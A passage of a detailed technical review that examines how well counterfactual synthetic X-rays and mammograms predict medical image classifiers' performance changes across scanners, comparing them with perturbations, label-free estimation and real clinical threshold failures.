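| Clearview CSm | 1,374 | 0.003 | 0.013, gamma | 0.019 |

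The counterfactual images had the lowest error for nine of the eleven cohorts. The column for the best perturbation overstates how well the older method would work in practice, because the best perturbation differs from row to row and a tester without a real cohort could not know which to pick. Gamma correction was the best single perturbation across the eight X-ray cohorts, with an average error of 0.036, compared with 0.016 for the counterfactual images.

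### Direction and size

The strongest evidence for the counterfactual images is how often they predicted whether performance would rise or fall. Classifiers trained on Philips images did better on Imaging Dynamics images than on their own test set. The counterfactual images predicted this gain but the perturbations did not, which is unsurprising because distorting an image seldom makes it easier to diagnose. Classifiers trained on Imaging Dynamics images did worse on Philips images, and the counterfactual images predicted that too. They predicted the direction of the change correctly for all 18 classifiers in the scanner test, all 36 when scanner and sex changed together, and 83% when only sex changed.

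These percentages are based on less independent evidence than one might expect from the number of classifiers. The 18 results in the scanner test come from two scanner changes, from Philips to Imaging Dynamics and back. For mammography, the predicted direction of the performance change was right in 26 of 27 cases (96%), but the real changes were drops, so always predicting a drop would probably have done as well.

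The predicted size of the effect is less reliable. On the Senograph 2000D, the counterfactual images were hardly better than gamma correction. Stammel and colleagues write that the perturbations suggested minimal degradation on these mammograms, so the largest error from the perturbations, 0.040, must be close to the real drop. If that drop was about 0.04, the counterfactual images, with an error of 0.031, predicted only about a quarter of it. A hospital that could tolerate a drop of 0.02 would then have wrongly accepted the classifier based on this test.

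Incomplete editing may be part of the reason. Roschewitz and colleagues measured a 77% success rate for mammograms from a similar generator. At that rate, a drop of 0.04 would shrink only to about 0.03, which is not enough to explain the result. But 77% is an average over all scanners, and the rate for the 2000D could be much lower because the machine is rare in EMBED.

### What a small cohort can measure

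Scores from the real cohorts are also imprecise, because some cohorts have few diseased cases. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each diseased image's place in the ranking. In a cohort with 54 cases of pneumonia, each case contributes up to 1/54, or 0.019. Moving one of these radiographs from the top of the ranking to near the bottom would change the score by more than twice the reported error for that cohort, 0.008. Three of the four cohorts for combined changes have between 54 and 65 cases, so the small errors for two of them, 0.003 and 0.008, are probably partly due to luck.

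Averaging over nine classifiers doesn't remove this uncertainty, because all nine were scored on the same patients. If the women in a cohort happened to have unusually faint pneumonia, every classifier would appear to do worse on women. The standard deviations that Stammel and colleagues report cover only the variation between classifiers, not the variation from using another sample of patients or training the generator again.

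Agreement with a real cohort also doesn't prove that the scanner caused the effect. If one manufacturer's machines were mostly used on sicker patients, signs of illness could appear in both the counterfactual images and the real cohort, and the results would agree mainly because of the illness, not the detector. The forecast might still be good for a hospital with a similar mix of patients and machines, but it could fail at one that uses the same machine for outpatients.

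### Pooled correlations and the choice between models

A buyer wants to know which of several classifiers will work best with a particular scanner. Stammel and colleagues report two correlations between synthetic and real performance shifts. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the paired shifts follow a straight line, and Kendall's τ measures how often the synthetic and real shifts put two classifiers in the same order.

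| Change | Classifier results | Pearson | Kendall's τ | Strongest perturbation, Pearson and τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 18 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.30 and 0.13 |
| Recorded sex | 18 | 0.85 | 0.70 | about 0.47 and at most 0.36 |
| Scanner and sex together | 36 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.44 and 0.43 |
| Mammography scanner | 27 | 0.69 | 0.53 | lower on both |

Each figure pools classifiers from different settings. In the X-ray scanner test, nine results are for a move to Philips and nine for a move to Imaging Dynamics. Pooling can produce a high correlation even when the test ranks the classifiers within each setting in the wrong order, as an example with invented numbers shows.

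| Setting | Classifier | Real shift | Synthetic shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 1 | A | −7 | −5 |
| Scanner 1 | B | −6 | −6 |
| Scanner 1 | C | −5 | −7 |
| Scanner 2 | D | 3 | 5 |
| Scanner 2 | E | 4 | 4 |
| Scanner 2 | F | 5 | 3 |

Pearson's correlation is 0.95, because both columns are low for scanner 1 and high for scanner 2. But a hospital with scanner 1 that followed the synthetic test would buy A, the worst of its three candidates. The problem is easier to see from Kendall's τ, which is (9 − 6)/15 = 0.20. Of the 15 pairs of classifiers, the two columns rank the nine with one classifier from each scanner in the same order, and the six with both from the same scanner in opposite orders.

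Stammel and colleagues do not report correlations within a setting, but their figures imply a lower limit. The following calculation is not in their paper and assumes no ties. Eighteen classifiers make 153 pairs, of which 9 × 9 = 81 combine the two settings and 72 lie within one. A τ of 0.49 means that the pairs the synthetic test put in the right order outnumber the others by 75. The lower limit is reached if all 81 mixed pairs are in the right order. The pairs within a setting must then contribute 75 − 81 = −6, which gives a τ within a setting of −6/72, or about −0.08. In that case, the synthetic test would have put 33 of the 72 pairs in the right order, slightly fewer than the 36 expected by chance.

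All 81 mixed pairs agree if every classifier lost performance on Philips and gained on Imaging Dynamics, on both synthetic and real images. The perfect agreement in sign and the description of the results make this likely. If some mixed pairs disagreed, τ within a setting would be higher, but 21 of the 81 would have to disagree to raise it to 0.5, which is hard to reconcile with a Pearson correlation of 0.93. With nine classifiers in each of two settings, a test with no ability to rank them would typically score within about 0.19 of zero, so a modest ability to rank could have gone unnoticed.

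The same count is more favourable for recorded sex, where τ within a setting is at least 26/72, or 0.36, meaning at least 68% of pairs are in the right order. When scanner and sex change together, 486 of the 630 pairs are mixed, and the lower limit on τ is about 0.24. For mammography, the lower limit is about −0.53, which rules out very little.

For a change of X-ray scanner, the pooled τ of 0.49 mostly reflects how well the test distinguishes harmful changes from helpful ones. This helps a hospital judge whether a new machine is a reason for concern, but gives it no grounds for preferring one classifier over another for that machine. Yet the nine candidates differed in design and random seed, which is the situation where underspecification makes a further test desirable.

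The correlations also concern the change in performance, whereas a buyer cares about the performance that remains. A classifier that falls from 0.90 to 0.85 is still better than one that falls from 0.82 to 0.81. The synthetic and real shifts are also both differences from the same in-distribution score, which can create a correlation on its own. If the in-distribution, synthetic and real scores varied independently and by equal amounts across classifiers, the two differences would still have a correlation of 0.5. This doesn't explain the synthetic images' advantage over the perturbations, which share the same starting score, but it makes a correlation near zero within a setting look worse.

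Stammel and colleagues have published their code and experiment configurations. Researchers with access to the two collections could use them to calculate τ separately for each target, calculate it for final scores as well as changes, and repeat the test with a newly trained generator.

### Forecasting no change

A tester with no synthetic images could assume that performance will stay the same. The error of this forecast is the average size of the real performance shift, and any stress test meant to predict that size should have a smaller error. Stammel and colleagues don't report the forecast's error, but their results allow a rough estimate.

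On Philips images, the perturbations underestimated the real drop in performance, with errors of up to 0.045. The drop must have been at least about that large, so the counterfactual images, with an error of 0.017, were clearly more accurate than a forecast of no change. On Imaging Dynamics images, performance rose. If blur predicted no gain for any classifier, the average rise was at most blur's error of 0.031, and so was the error of a forecast of no change. The counterfactual images were off by 0.032. They correctly predicted a rise, but the gain they predicted for some classifiers must have been far too large.

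The mammography results are similarly mixed. Judging by the perturbations' errors, the real drops were roughly 0.04 on the 2000D, 0.005 on the Lorad and 0.02 on the Clearview, so a forecast of no change would have been wrong by those amounts. The counterfactual images had errors of 0.031, 0.007 and 0.003, respectively. They improved greatly on the no-change forecast for the Clearview, but little or not at all for the other two scanners.

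*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that an elaborate forecast can do much worse than this simple one. The study uses tables, not images, and its classifier predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. It compares two established methods. Importance weighting gives more weight to labelled old cases that resemble the new ones, which is correct if the customers have changed. Optimal transport moves the recorded values of old cases towards the new ones and keeps their labels, which is correct if only the way the values are recorded has changed. The table shows the error in the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity.

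| What changed | No-change forecast | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A database fault erased the activity of half the customers | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only when it assumed the right cause, and neither beat the forecast of no change when both causes were present. A counterfactual test of a scanner makes the same kind of assumption as optimal transport, because it alters the recorded image and keeps the patient's label. A new hospital usually has different patients as well as a different scanner. The matched cohorts in PadChest and EMBED remove much of the difference in patients, so they are a favourable case for the counterfactual method.

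### Estimating performance from unlabelled images

The generator needs images from the target scanner, so a tester could instead run the classifier on those images and estimate its performance from its scores. Stammel and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations do not include every method of predicting performance. Two of Stammel's co-authors, Mélanie Roschewitz and Ben Glocker, have worked on estimating performance from classifier scores.

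The simplest version uses the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. If these probabilities are well calibrated, a classifier with an average confidence of 0.85 is right about 85% of the time. Neural networks are usually overconfident, so researchers correct the estimate with labelled images from the original source. One correction, difference of confidences, subtracts the fall in average confidence from the known accuracy. If a classifier has an accuracy of 0.90 on the old images and its average confidence falls from 0.92 on those images to 0.88 on the new ones, its estimated accuracy is 0.86. Another correction, average thresholded confidence, matches the accuracy of 0.90 by picking the confidence threshold that 90% of the old images exceed. If 84% of the new images exceed it, the estimate is 0.84.

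Accuracy is of little use for a rare disease. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies these corrections separately to the images the classifier flags and to those it does not. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,000 unlabelled radiographs, and the method estimates that 40% of the flagged images and 2% of the others show the disease. That makes 40 true positives and 18 missed cases, so the estimated sensitivity is 40/58, or 0.69. Repeating the calculation at 100 thresholds gives an estimated AUC, and the same estimates would also give an average precision.

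Flühmann and colleagues tested the methods on chest X-rays from CheXpert, PadChest and the NIH, with separate classifiers for pleural effusion, an enlarged heart and pneumothorax. The estimated accuracy was off by 0.007 on average for new images from the classifier's own source, and by about 0.05 for images from the other two collections. The second error is larger than any of the errors for counterfactual images in PadChest and EMBED, but the two sets of results are not comparable because Flühmann and colleagues moved classifiers between countries, did not match the cohorts, and measured accuracy instead of average precision.

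Confidence is a poor basis for estimating a classifier's performance when the classifier makes errors with high confidence. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) explain in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* that a classifier's probabilities reflect how much the classes overlap, but not whether its training data included similar images. Flühmann and colleagues showed a related weakness by adding two white bars to radiographs so that, in training, the bars usually appeared with an effusion. When this link was weaker in the test images, the performance estimates fell, as they should, but not far enough. A stress test that adds or removes the suspected shortcut is better suited to that problem.

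Changes in prevalence caused more problems. When Flühmann and colleagues varied the share of images with an effusion from 5% to 95%, every method became inaccurate as the share moved away from the original 38%. The unmatched PadChest cohorts would pose this problem because pneumonia appears on 6.1% of one manufacturer's images and 2.0% of the other's. Counterfactual images avoid it only because they keep the original prevalence, so the tester still has to correct for the hospital's real prevalence.

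Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, address a different fault, which is that classifiers trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. A single correction for both can make the estimates for each class worse. Their tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each class and combines several measures of confidence. Across six tasks, which include photographs and medical images, they report a 43% lower error than existing methods for real-world classification. Roschewitz and Glocker also co-wrote this paper. The method's forerunner, *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores* (2022), proposes that a hospital use such estimates to decide whether a classifier meets its acceptance criteria. *Estimating Test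 Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift* (2022) tests the approach on mammography, skin and tissue images, with a change of scanner among the shifts.

When ranking models, the equivalent of forecasting no change is to keep their order from the original test set. In *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026) compared this with a ranking from unlabelled images. Their task, classifying pneumonia in PadChest, was very close to that of Stammel and colleagues. They ranked six large pretrained models, five medical and one general-purpose, and the labelled images came from one of three American collections.

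One method sorts the unlabelled images by a model's score and divides them into groups. For each group, it trains two small classifiers. The first treats every image in the group as healthy and uses labelled images of diseased patients as the other class. The second treats every image in the group as diseased and uses labelled images of healthy patients. The method then tests both classifiers on labelled images. If one performs much better than the other, the group probably consists mostly of one class. A model that produces many such groups has separated the diseased patients from the healthy ones.

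When the models had a small classification layer trained on the labelled images, this method's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the true one, whichever collection supplied the labels. Spearman's correlation compares positions in two rankings, and with six models, 0.94 means two neighbours have swapped places. Ranking by the original AUC gave correlations of 1.00, 0.83 and 0.94 for the three collections. Without the extra layer, the original AUC did better for two of the three. This method's advantage appeared mainly when labels were scarce. With 100 labelled NIH images for the evaluation, its correlation averaged 0.91, against 0.75 for the original AUC.

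The original ranking is thus a strong alternative when candidates differ clearly, such as a general-purpose model and a specialised one. It can't separate candidates with the same in-distribution score. Larrea and colleagues also matched the share of pneumonia in the unlabelled set to that in the labelled set. This required the PadChest labels, which a hospital would not have, although they regard the matching as a control rather than part of the method.

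A direct comparison would take little extra work, because the 18 classifiers from the X-ray scanner test and the real cohorts already exist. Researchers could hide the cohorts' labels, estimate each classifier's performance from its scores, and compare the errors with those of the estimates from counterfactual images. If the estimates from unlabelled real images were more accurate, the case for the generator would depend on its ability to show which attribute is responsible for a change in performance, rather than on its forecasts. Researchers could also fit a perturbation to the same unlabelled images, for example by matching the distribution of pixel brightness to that of the target scanner. This would be a fairer baseline than using the same gamma of 1.7 for every scanner.

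### Synthetic test data for tables

Evidence from medical tables is more favourable to synthetic data. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, trained predictive models on cancer records from the United States and used synthetic records to predict how well the models would perform in the United Kingdom. They assumed a tester knows how a few columns, such as age, are distributed among British patients. They drew values for these columns from that distribution, and a generator trained on American records filled in the rest of each row. This works if the other columns depend on the known ones in the same way in both countries.

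The study of synthetic records included the baselines that are missing from the imaging study. Across seven kinds of model, accuracy estimates from the synthetic records had an average error of 0.023. Assuming that the American result would carry over unchanged gave an error of 0.258. Three methods with access to all the unlabelled British records had errors of 0.201 to 0.249. The synthetic records also ranked the models correctly, which the baselines did not. This ranking is for a single target, so it does not have the pooling problem of the X-ray results.

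van Breugel and colleagues suggest that the label-free methods did badly because they rely on probabilities, which many models for tables do not estimate well. That can't be the whole explanation, since for the neural network among the seven, average threshold confidence was still off by 0.140 and the synthetic records by 0.009. Label-free methods for tables have developed since then. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, present one designed for classifiers on tabular data.

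The result does not transfer directly to radiographs. A generator for tables produces a new patient's record, including the outcome, whereas a counterfactual image shows an existing patient and keeps the old label. Changing the age in a table only means changing a number, but changing it in an image requires preserving the patient's anatomy. The approach to small cohorts does carry over. In a separate experiment, van Breugel and colleagues estimated a model's performance on small subgroups, such as young women or Black men, using either synthetic records or the few real records in the test set. They compared both estimates with the model's performance on a much larger set of real people. The average error was 11.9 with synthetic records and 20.3 with the real ones. A real cohort with 54 cases of pneumonia may likewise be a less accurate standard than it appears, and part of the measured disagreement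 between synthetic and real results could come from error in the real results.

They also trained several generators from different random starting values and used the spread of the results as a margin of error. With five or ten generators, the resulting intervals were narrower than those from resampling the real test data and contained the true performance more often. Stammel and colleagues trained only one generator per collection, so their results don't show how much a second one would have changed the forecast. The choice of generator mattered a great deal in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment with chest X-rays made from scratch.

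## Audits of existing models and gains from training

Comparisons with matched real cohorts cover only a few scanners. Researchers also use counterfactual images to audit models with unknown faults and to add to training data. Success in either use is indirect evidence that the images make good test data, because neither use compares a predicted performance shift with a real one.

### Four pretrained models on edited X-rays

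Cooke and colleagues used RoentMod, their prompt-based editor, to audit four public models that each detect several diseases in chest X-rays. Two are DenseNets from the TorchXRayVision library, one trained on four collections and the other only on NIH images. The other two, Ark+ and Google's ElixrB, are foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data as a basis for many tasks.

The researchers started with radiographs that had no documented abnormality. They made six edited versions of each, adding an enlarged heart, pulmonary oedema, pleural effusion, pneumonia, a hernia or a lung mass, and ran all seven images through each model. The models' probabilities are not on a common scale, so the researchers converted each one to a percentile among the same model's predictions for the whole collection. They then measured the median change in percentile between each original and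 its edited version.

A model that recognised each disease by its own signs would raise its score for the added disease and change its other scores little, but none of the four models did this. ElixrB's scores for pneumonia and oedema rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ reacted least overall, but adding a lung mass raised its scores for all the findings by 20 to 58 points. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut for predicting others.

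A large rise in percentile does not necessarily change a diagnosis. The originals had no findings, so they probably started near the bottom of each ranking. An image that climbs 58 points in the oedema ranking from the 10th percentile reaches the 68th. Only 7.1% of the radiographs in MIMIC-CXR, the collection used for the main audit, are labelled with oedema, so a threshold that flagged that share of images would lie near the 93rd percentile, and the edited image would still count as free of oedema. For pneumonia, the share is 19.8%, which puts the threshold near the 80th percentile. A rise of 75 points from the 10th percentile would reach the 85th and cross it. The audit would be more useful to a hospital if it also reported how many answers changed at a threshold used in practice.

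### Shortcut or correct answer?

Some of these higher scores may be correct, because RoentMod's images often show diseases that were not in the prompt. For most prompts, readers reported an unrequested enlarged heart in up to half of the images. They also reported oedema in 46% of the images prompted for an enlarged heart.

Cooke and colleagues address this by comparing each model's median predicted probability with the share of images in which the readers saw the finding. The readers are the right kind of reference because they did not know the prompts and had no connection with the audited models. But the median is a poor choice. Suppose 40% of the images prompted for pneumonia show an enlarged heart, and a perfect model gives those images a probability of 0.99 and the rest 0.01. Its mean probability is 0.40, in line with the readers, but its median is 0.01. The comparison also depends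 on the models' probabilities being well calibrated, a dependence the percentiles were meant to avoid.

Comparing individual images would better distinguish between the two explanations. For each prompt, researchers could keep only the edited images in which the reader marked the heart as normal, and check whether the model's score for an enlarged heart still rose. With 100 images per prompt, most prompts would have at least 50 left.

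The evidence of a fault is stronger for hernia. Adding oedema changed the models' hernia scores, although readers seldom saw unprompted, medically unrelated diseases in the images. The models may have reacted to the oedema, to the enlarged heart that usually came with it, or to traces left by the generator. Both foundation models tended to report oedema whatever disease RoentMod had added. They take images of 1,024 pixels on each side, compared with 224 for the two DenseNets, so they could still be affected by fine traces that shrinking would remove. The audit had no null-intervention control, such as redrawing a normal radiograph with a prompt for a normal chest, which could have revealed such an effect.

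The researchers also retrained a model with RoentMod images and repeated the audit. Most of the unwanted rises disappeared, but the check is partly circular because the same generator made the training and audit images. In addition, for diseases that the prompt did not name, the readers' rates were both the training labels and the audit reference. Because each edit added only one disease, the retrained model also tended to underestimate a second disease when one was already present.

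### One black box explaining another

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object more generally to using generators in audits. A generator is itself a network that nobody fully understands, so when the classifier's output changes, the auditor cannot easily tell whether the cause lies in the classifier or in how the generator tends to alter images.

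*DeCoDEx* (2024) illustrates the problem with chest X-rays from CheXpert, some of which had an artificial black dot that was correlated with the disease. The researchers used a diffusion model to generate images that would change the classifier's answer. In the examples shown, the model mostly altered the dot. When a dot detector also guided the generation, the model left the dot alone and altered the signs of disease. An auditor who saw only one of these sets of generated images would conclude that the classifier relied on whichever feature had changed, the dot or the disease.

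Kelly and colleagues propose a method that doesn't use a generator. It looks for changes that would make a classifier detect a tumour in an image it classifies as healthy. The method first finds the most similar image that the classifier labels as diseased. A program then covers different parts of that image to find a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the diagnosis. Next, the method selects a small area of the healthy image and gradually moves its pixel values towards those of the minimal set. If the classification doesn't change, it tries a larger area. The method needs no further training and gives the same result every time.

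Kelly and colleagues evaluated the method on brain MRI and photographs of skin lesions, not on X-rays. The method also looks for a small change that reverses the classifier's output, rather than for the effect of a particular scanner, and they explicitly do not require the result to be clinically plausible. Predicting how a Senograph 2000D would change a mammogram requires information about that scanner, which the classifier under test does not contain. The tester therefore needs a model of the scanner, either learned from images or built from physics.

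The objection also applies less strongly to RoentMod than to the generator in *DeCoDEx*, because the audited classifiers had no influence on the edits. All four models received the same images, so differences in their responses cannot come from the images alone. Independent validation answers another part of the objection, because readers checked RoentMod's edits for requested and unrequested diseases. However, they could not rule out changes invisible to a person.

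### Training on pairs of scanners

Roschewitz and colleagues originally built their scanner generator for training. They use contrastive learning, which trains a network on unlabelled images to give similar representations to two views of the same image and different ones to views of different images. For two views a and b of one image, the loss in SimCLR, a common version, is

L = −log [ exp(s(a, b)/τ) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(s(a, k)/τ) ],

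where s is the cosine of the angle between two representations, τ is a constant, and k runs over all the other views in the batch, including b. Developers usually make the two views by cropping an image and changing its colours. Roschewitz and colleagues instead paired each real image with a counterfactual from a randomly chosen scanner, then applied the usual distortions to both. The network therefore learns to ignore whatever the scanner change altered. Afterwards, they trained classifiers on its representations, using only real images with labels.

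They tested these classifiers on five collections, three of chest X-rays and two of mammograms. The gains were largest with few labels and rare scanners. With 3,249 labelled PadChest images and the pretrained network frozen, the AUC for pneumonia rose by 0.025 on Imaging Dynamics machines and by 0.006 on Philips ones. With 2,230 labelled mammograms from EMBED, the AUC for breast density rose by 0.03 on the Clearview CSm and by 0.007 on the Lorad Selenia. On VinDr-Mammo, a Vietnamese collection that neither the generator nor the pretraining had used, the gain was 0.04 to 0.06 with about 560 to 1,120 labels. With all the labels available, the different kinds of pretraining often performed about equally well.

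A control experiment shows that the gain came from pairing each counterfactual with its original. When the researchers trained another network on the same real and synthetic images but treated each counterfactual as a separate image, the results were less consistent and usually worse. A simple classifier could identify the scanner from this network's representations with a balanced accuracy of 87%, compared with 68% after paired training. Changing the recorded sex instead of the scanner also helped, raising the AUC for women in PadChest by 0.02 with 3,249 labels. On a third collection, RSNA Pneumonia, the gap between the sexes narrowed partly because the results for men got slightly worse.

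Lafargue-Hauret, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel-Level Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Medical Image Segmentation*, extended the idea to tracing the lungs, which is difficult when an effusion hides part of them. They changed the scanner, the effusion or both, and trained the network to give matching pixels similar representations. Their best version without outlines in pretraining reached a Dice score of 92.76, compared with 92.26 for an earlier pixel-based method. Their best version with computer-made outlines reached 93.93, compared with 93.65 for ordinary pretraining on the same outlines. Both gains are much smaller than the standard deviations of about 2 to 3 points across the five rounds of testing, which shared only 70 hand-drawn outlines. A second version with outlines scored 93.15, below ordinary pretraining, although they write in the conclusion that both versions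 outperformed it. They also did not include a version of the new method without counterfactuals, so the results do not show how much the counterfactuals contributed.

### Removing a planted shortcut

Xing and colleagues used RadCF to repair the effusion classifiers in which they had planted a link between view and disease. They added a copy of each training image with the view changed and the effusion label kept. They compared this with adding extra copies of images with rare combinations of view and effusion, and with applying ordinary distortions such as rotation and cropping. Each method used the same total number of images. The table shows the results for the strongest bias.

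| Training data | Answers that changed with the view | AUC, changed view | AUC, real images | AUC gap between views, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased images only | 59.3% | 0.531 | 0.703 | 0.084 |
| With extra copies of rare combinations | 46.8% | 0.581 | 0.734 | 0.030 |
| With ordinary distortions | 65.5% | 0.528 | 0.714 | 0.036 |
| With counterfactual images | 11.5% | 0.683 | 0.712 | 0.071 |

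The repair looks almost complete on synthetic images. On real images, the AUC rose by only 0.009, well within the variation between training runs, and the gap between the two views hardly narrowed. Copying the rare cases gave better averages for both the AUC and the gap on real images, though the AUC difference is also within that variation.

One explanation is that the classifier learned to give the same answer to a radiograph and its generated partner, which the training rewarded, without becoming much better at recognising effusions in real patients. Xing and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem and used different variants of RadCF for the training images and the audit, though the main text and the appendix differ on which variant made the training images. Two variants of one generator can still share errors. Repeating the audit with an unrelated generator would be a better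 check, and using real radiographs in which view and effusion are not correlated would be better still.

### Half a million synthetic X-rays

Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, trained classifiers on a much larger scale. Their generator, RoentGen-v2, creates chest X-rays from scratch, using a prompt with the patient's age, sex and race and a summary of the findings, so the images are not counterfactuals of real patients. The researchers generated 565,154 images and compared mixing them with about 66,000 real images from MIMIC-CXR to training on the synthetic images first and the real ones afterwards. The table gives the AUC averaged over diseases.

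| Real test images | Real training images only | Mixed | Synthetic first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (in-distribution) | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

The average relative gain was 6.5% for synthetic pretraining and 2.7% for mixing. Pretraining also reduced the underdiagnosis gap by 19.3% on average. This gap is the difference between the highest and lowest rates, across patient groups, at which models wrongly classify diseased patients as having no finding. However, the gap in AUC between groups defined by sex and age grew by 6.8% on PadChest. Pretraining may have helped more than mixing because later training on real images could correct errors learned from the synthetic ones.

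Cooke and colleagues also report gains on real images when they compare their retrained model with the library's NIH-trained DenseNet. On NIH images, the AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.96 for oedema and from 0.88 to 0.99 for hernia. These are the two rarest of the six diseases in that collection, with 268 and 191 images, so thousands of extra examples might have helped even without removing a shortcut. On PadChest, five of the six AUCs rose by 0.01 to 0.11, and the AUC for lung mass fell by 0.01. The DenseNet was ready-made, so differences in training procedure could also explain part of the gains.

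### Why training gains are weak evidence for testing

Unrealistic images can be useful for training. Developers commonly start X-ray classifiers from networks trained on ordinary photographs, and Lafargue-Hauret and colleagues' distortions include solarization, which inverts the bright parts of an image. A classifier's score on such images would be a poor estimate of its performance in a hospital. During training, the classifier can average out many errors and also learn from real images, whereas every error in a test image or its label counts towards the score.

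A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose a generator makes the label wrong for a random share η of the images, equally often for diseased and healthy patients. If p is the true probability of disease for an image, the probability that its label is "diseased" becomes

η + (1 − 2η)p.

As long as η is below one half, this rises with p, so a classifier with enough training data can still learn to rank patients correctly. But if the same images are used as test data, a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.90 will score only 0.90(1 − η) + 0.10η, which is 0.74 when η = 0.2.

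Existing disease classifiers had an average AUC of 0.88 on real images and 0.81 on synthetic images from RoentGen-v2. Pretraining on the synthetic images improved performance on all five real test sets, but a tester who used them as a test set might have reported a 0.07 drop in AUC that was not caused by a new hospital or patient group.

The pairing experiment is somewhat stronger evidence, because contrastive training teaches the network to ignore whatever differs between the two images. If the generator had often erased pneumonia or altered breast density, the network would have learned to ignore those too, and performance should have suffered. The gains therefore suggest that the scanner edits mostly preserved the features the classifiers needed, but they do not show that the edits reproduced the scanner accurately. Roschewitz and colleagues repeated the mammography training with a generator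 they had stopped early. A scanner classifier assigned its edited images to the intended scanner only 49% of the time, yet the resulting networks still matched or outperformed ordinary contrastive training. A stress test using a generator that failed on half the images, however, would miss about half of the scanner's effect.

A further round of training raised the generator's success rate to 96%. This improved results on the rarest scanner, the Senographe Pristina, by up to 0.04, but made no difference on the Senograph 2000D. Training results would therefore not have revealed a problem with the 2000D, the scanner on which Stammel and colleagues' mammography forecasts had the largest error.

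## Scanner changes in clinics and what regulators accept

Experiments on stored images cannot show how a classifier behaves in clinical use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a live test of Google's mammography system at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24. The system read 9,266 cases without influencing any woman's care. The researchers had set its threshold using images from about 2016. After two weeks, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

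The system's per-breast AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older images from these two services. It ranked cancerous breasts above healthy ones just as well as before, but the threshold was now wrong.

A change of machine probably contributed. In the older images from all five services in the study, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on Hologic's newer Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on its earlier Lorad Selenia. But Kelly and colleagues also found that the human readers had become more specific since 2016 and that the mix of cases had changed. They didn't separate the effects of these three changes.

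Raising the threshold lowered the system's recall rate to 6.7% at one service and 10.0% at the other. The first human reader's rate was 4.7% at both. The researchers had aimed to keep the system within two percentage points of that reader. It just met this target at the 6.7% service and missed it by more than three points at the other.

### How a threshold can fail while the AUC holds

Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for healthy women and 2 for women with cancer. A threshold of 1 gives 84% sensitivity and 84% specificity. If a new scanner adds 0.5 to every score, the AUC stays at 0.92 because the order of the women has not changed. Sensitivity rises to 93%, but the false positive rate rises from 16% to 31%. If the scanner instead subtracts 0.5, the AUC is still 0.92, but sensitivity falls to 69%.

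A stress test that reports only the AUC would miss both failures. The AUC of Stammel and colleagues' density classifiers apparently fell by only about 0.005 between the Selenia Dimensions and the Lorad Selenia, the same two machines on which the recall rate of Google's system differed so much. Density classification and cancer detection are different tasks, so the classifiers' thresholds may have worked on both machines, but the AUC cannot show whether they did.

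A change in the patients can have the same effect. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) set the thresholds of three AI systems on real Swedish mammograms that deliberately did not represent the screening population (*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*). Leaving out women with extremely dense breasts made no significant difference to the AUC. But applying the resulting thresholds to all women raised the false positive rate by 27% to 35% compared with a threshold set on a representative group.

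### The same threshold on different machines

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The system gives each case a score from 0 to 100. They looked for the threshold that maximised sensitivity plus specificity, first for all the mammography machines together and then for each one.

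| | Siemens Inspiration | Philips L50 | GE Pristina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Flagged at the common threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Sensitivity at the common threshold | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Flagged at its own threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Sensitivity at its own threshold | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |

Scores on the Philips machine still averaged about ten points lower after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other patient characteristics. At the common threshold, the system missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found in screening on that machine. Because the system flagged so few women, a programme that checked only for too many recalls would have seen no sign of a problem.

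Giving the Philips machine its own threshold recovered only part of the lost sensitivity. Blum and colleagues suspect that the system had seen too few Philips images in training. The system's manufacturer says the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The Philips figures are based on 35 cancers, including two that appeared between screenings, and the 77.1% sensitivity has a 95% confidence interval of 59.9% to 89.6%. The researchers also chose and evaluated the thresholds on the same cases, so the machine-specific results are probably somewhat optimistic.

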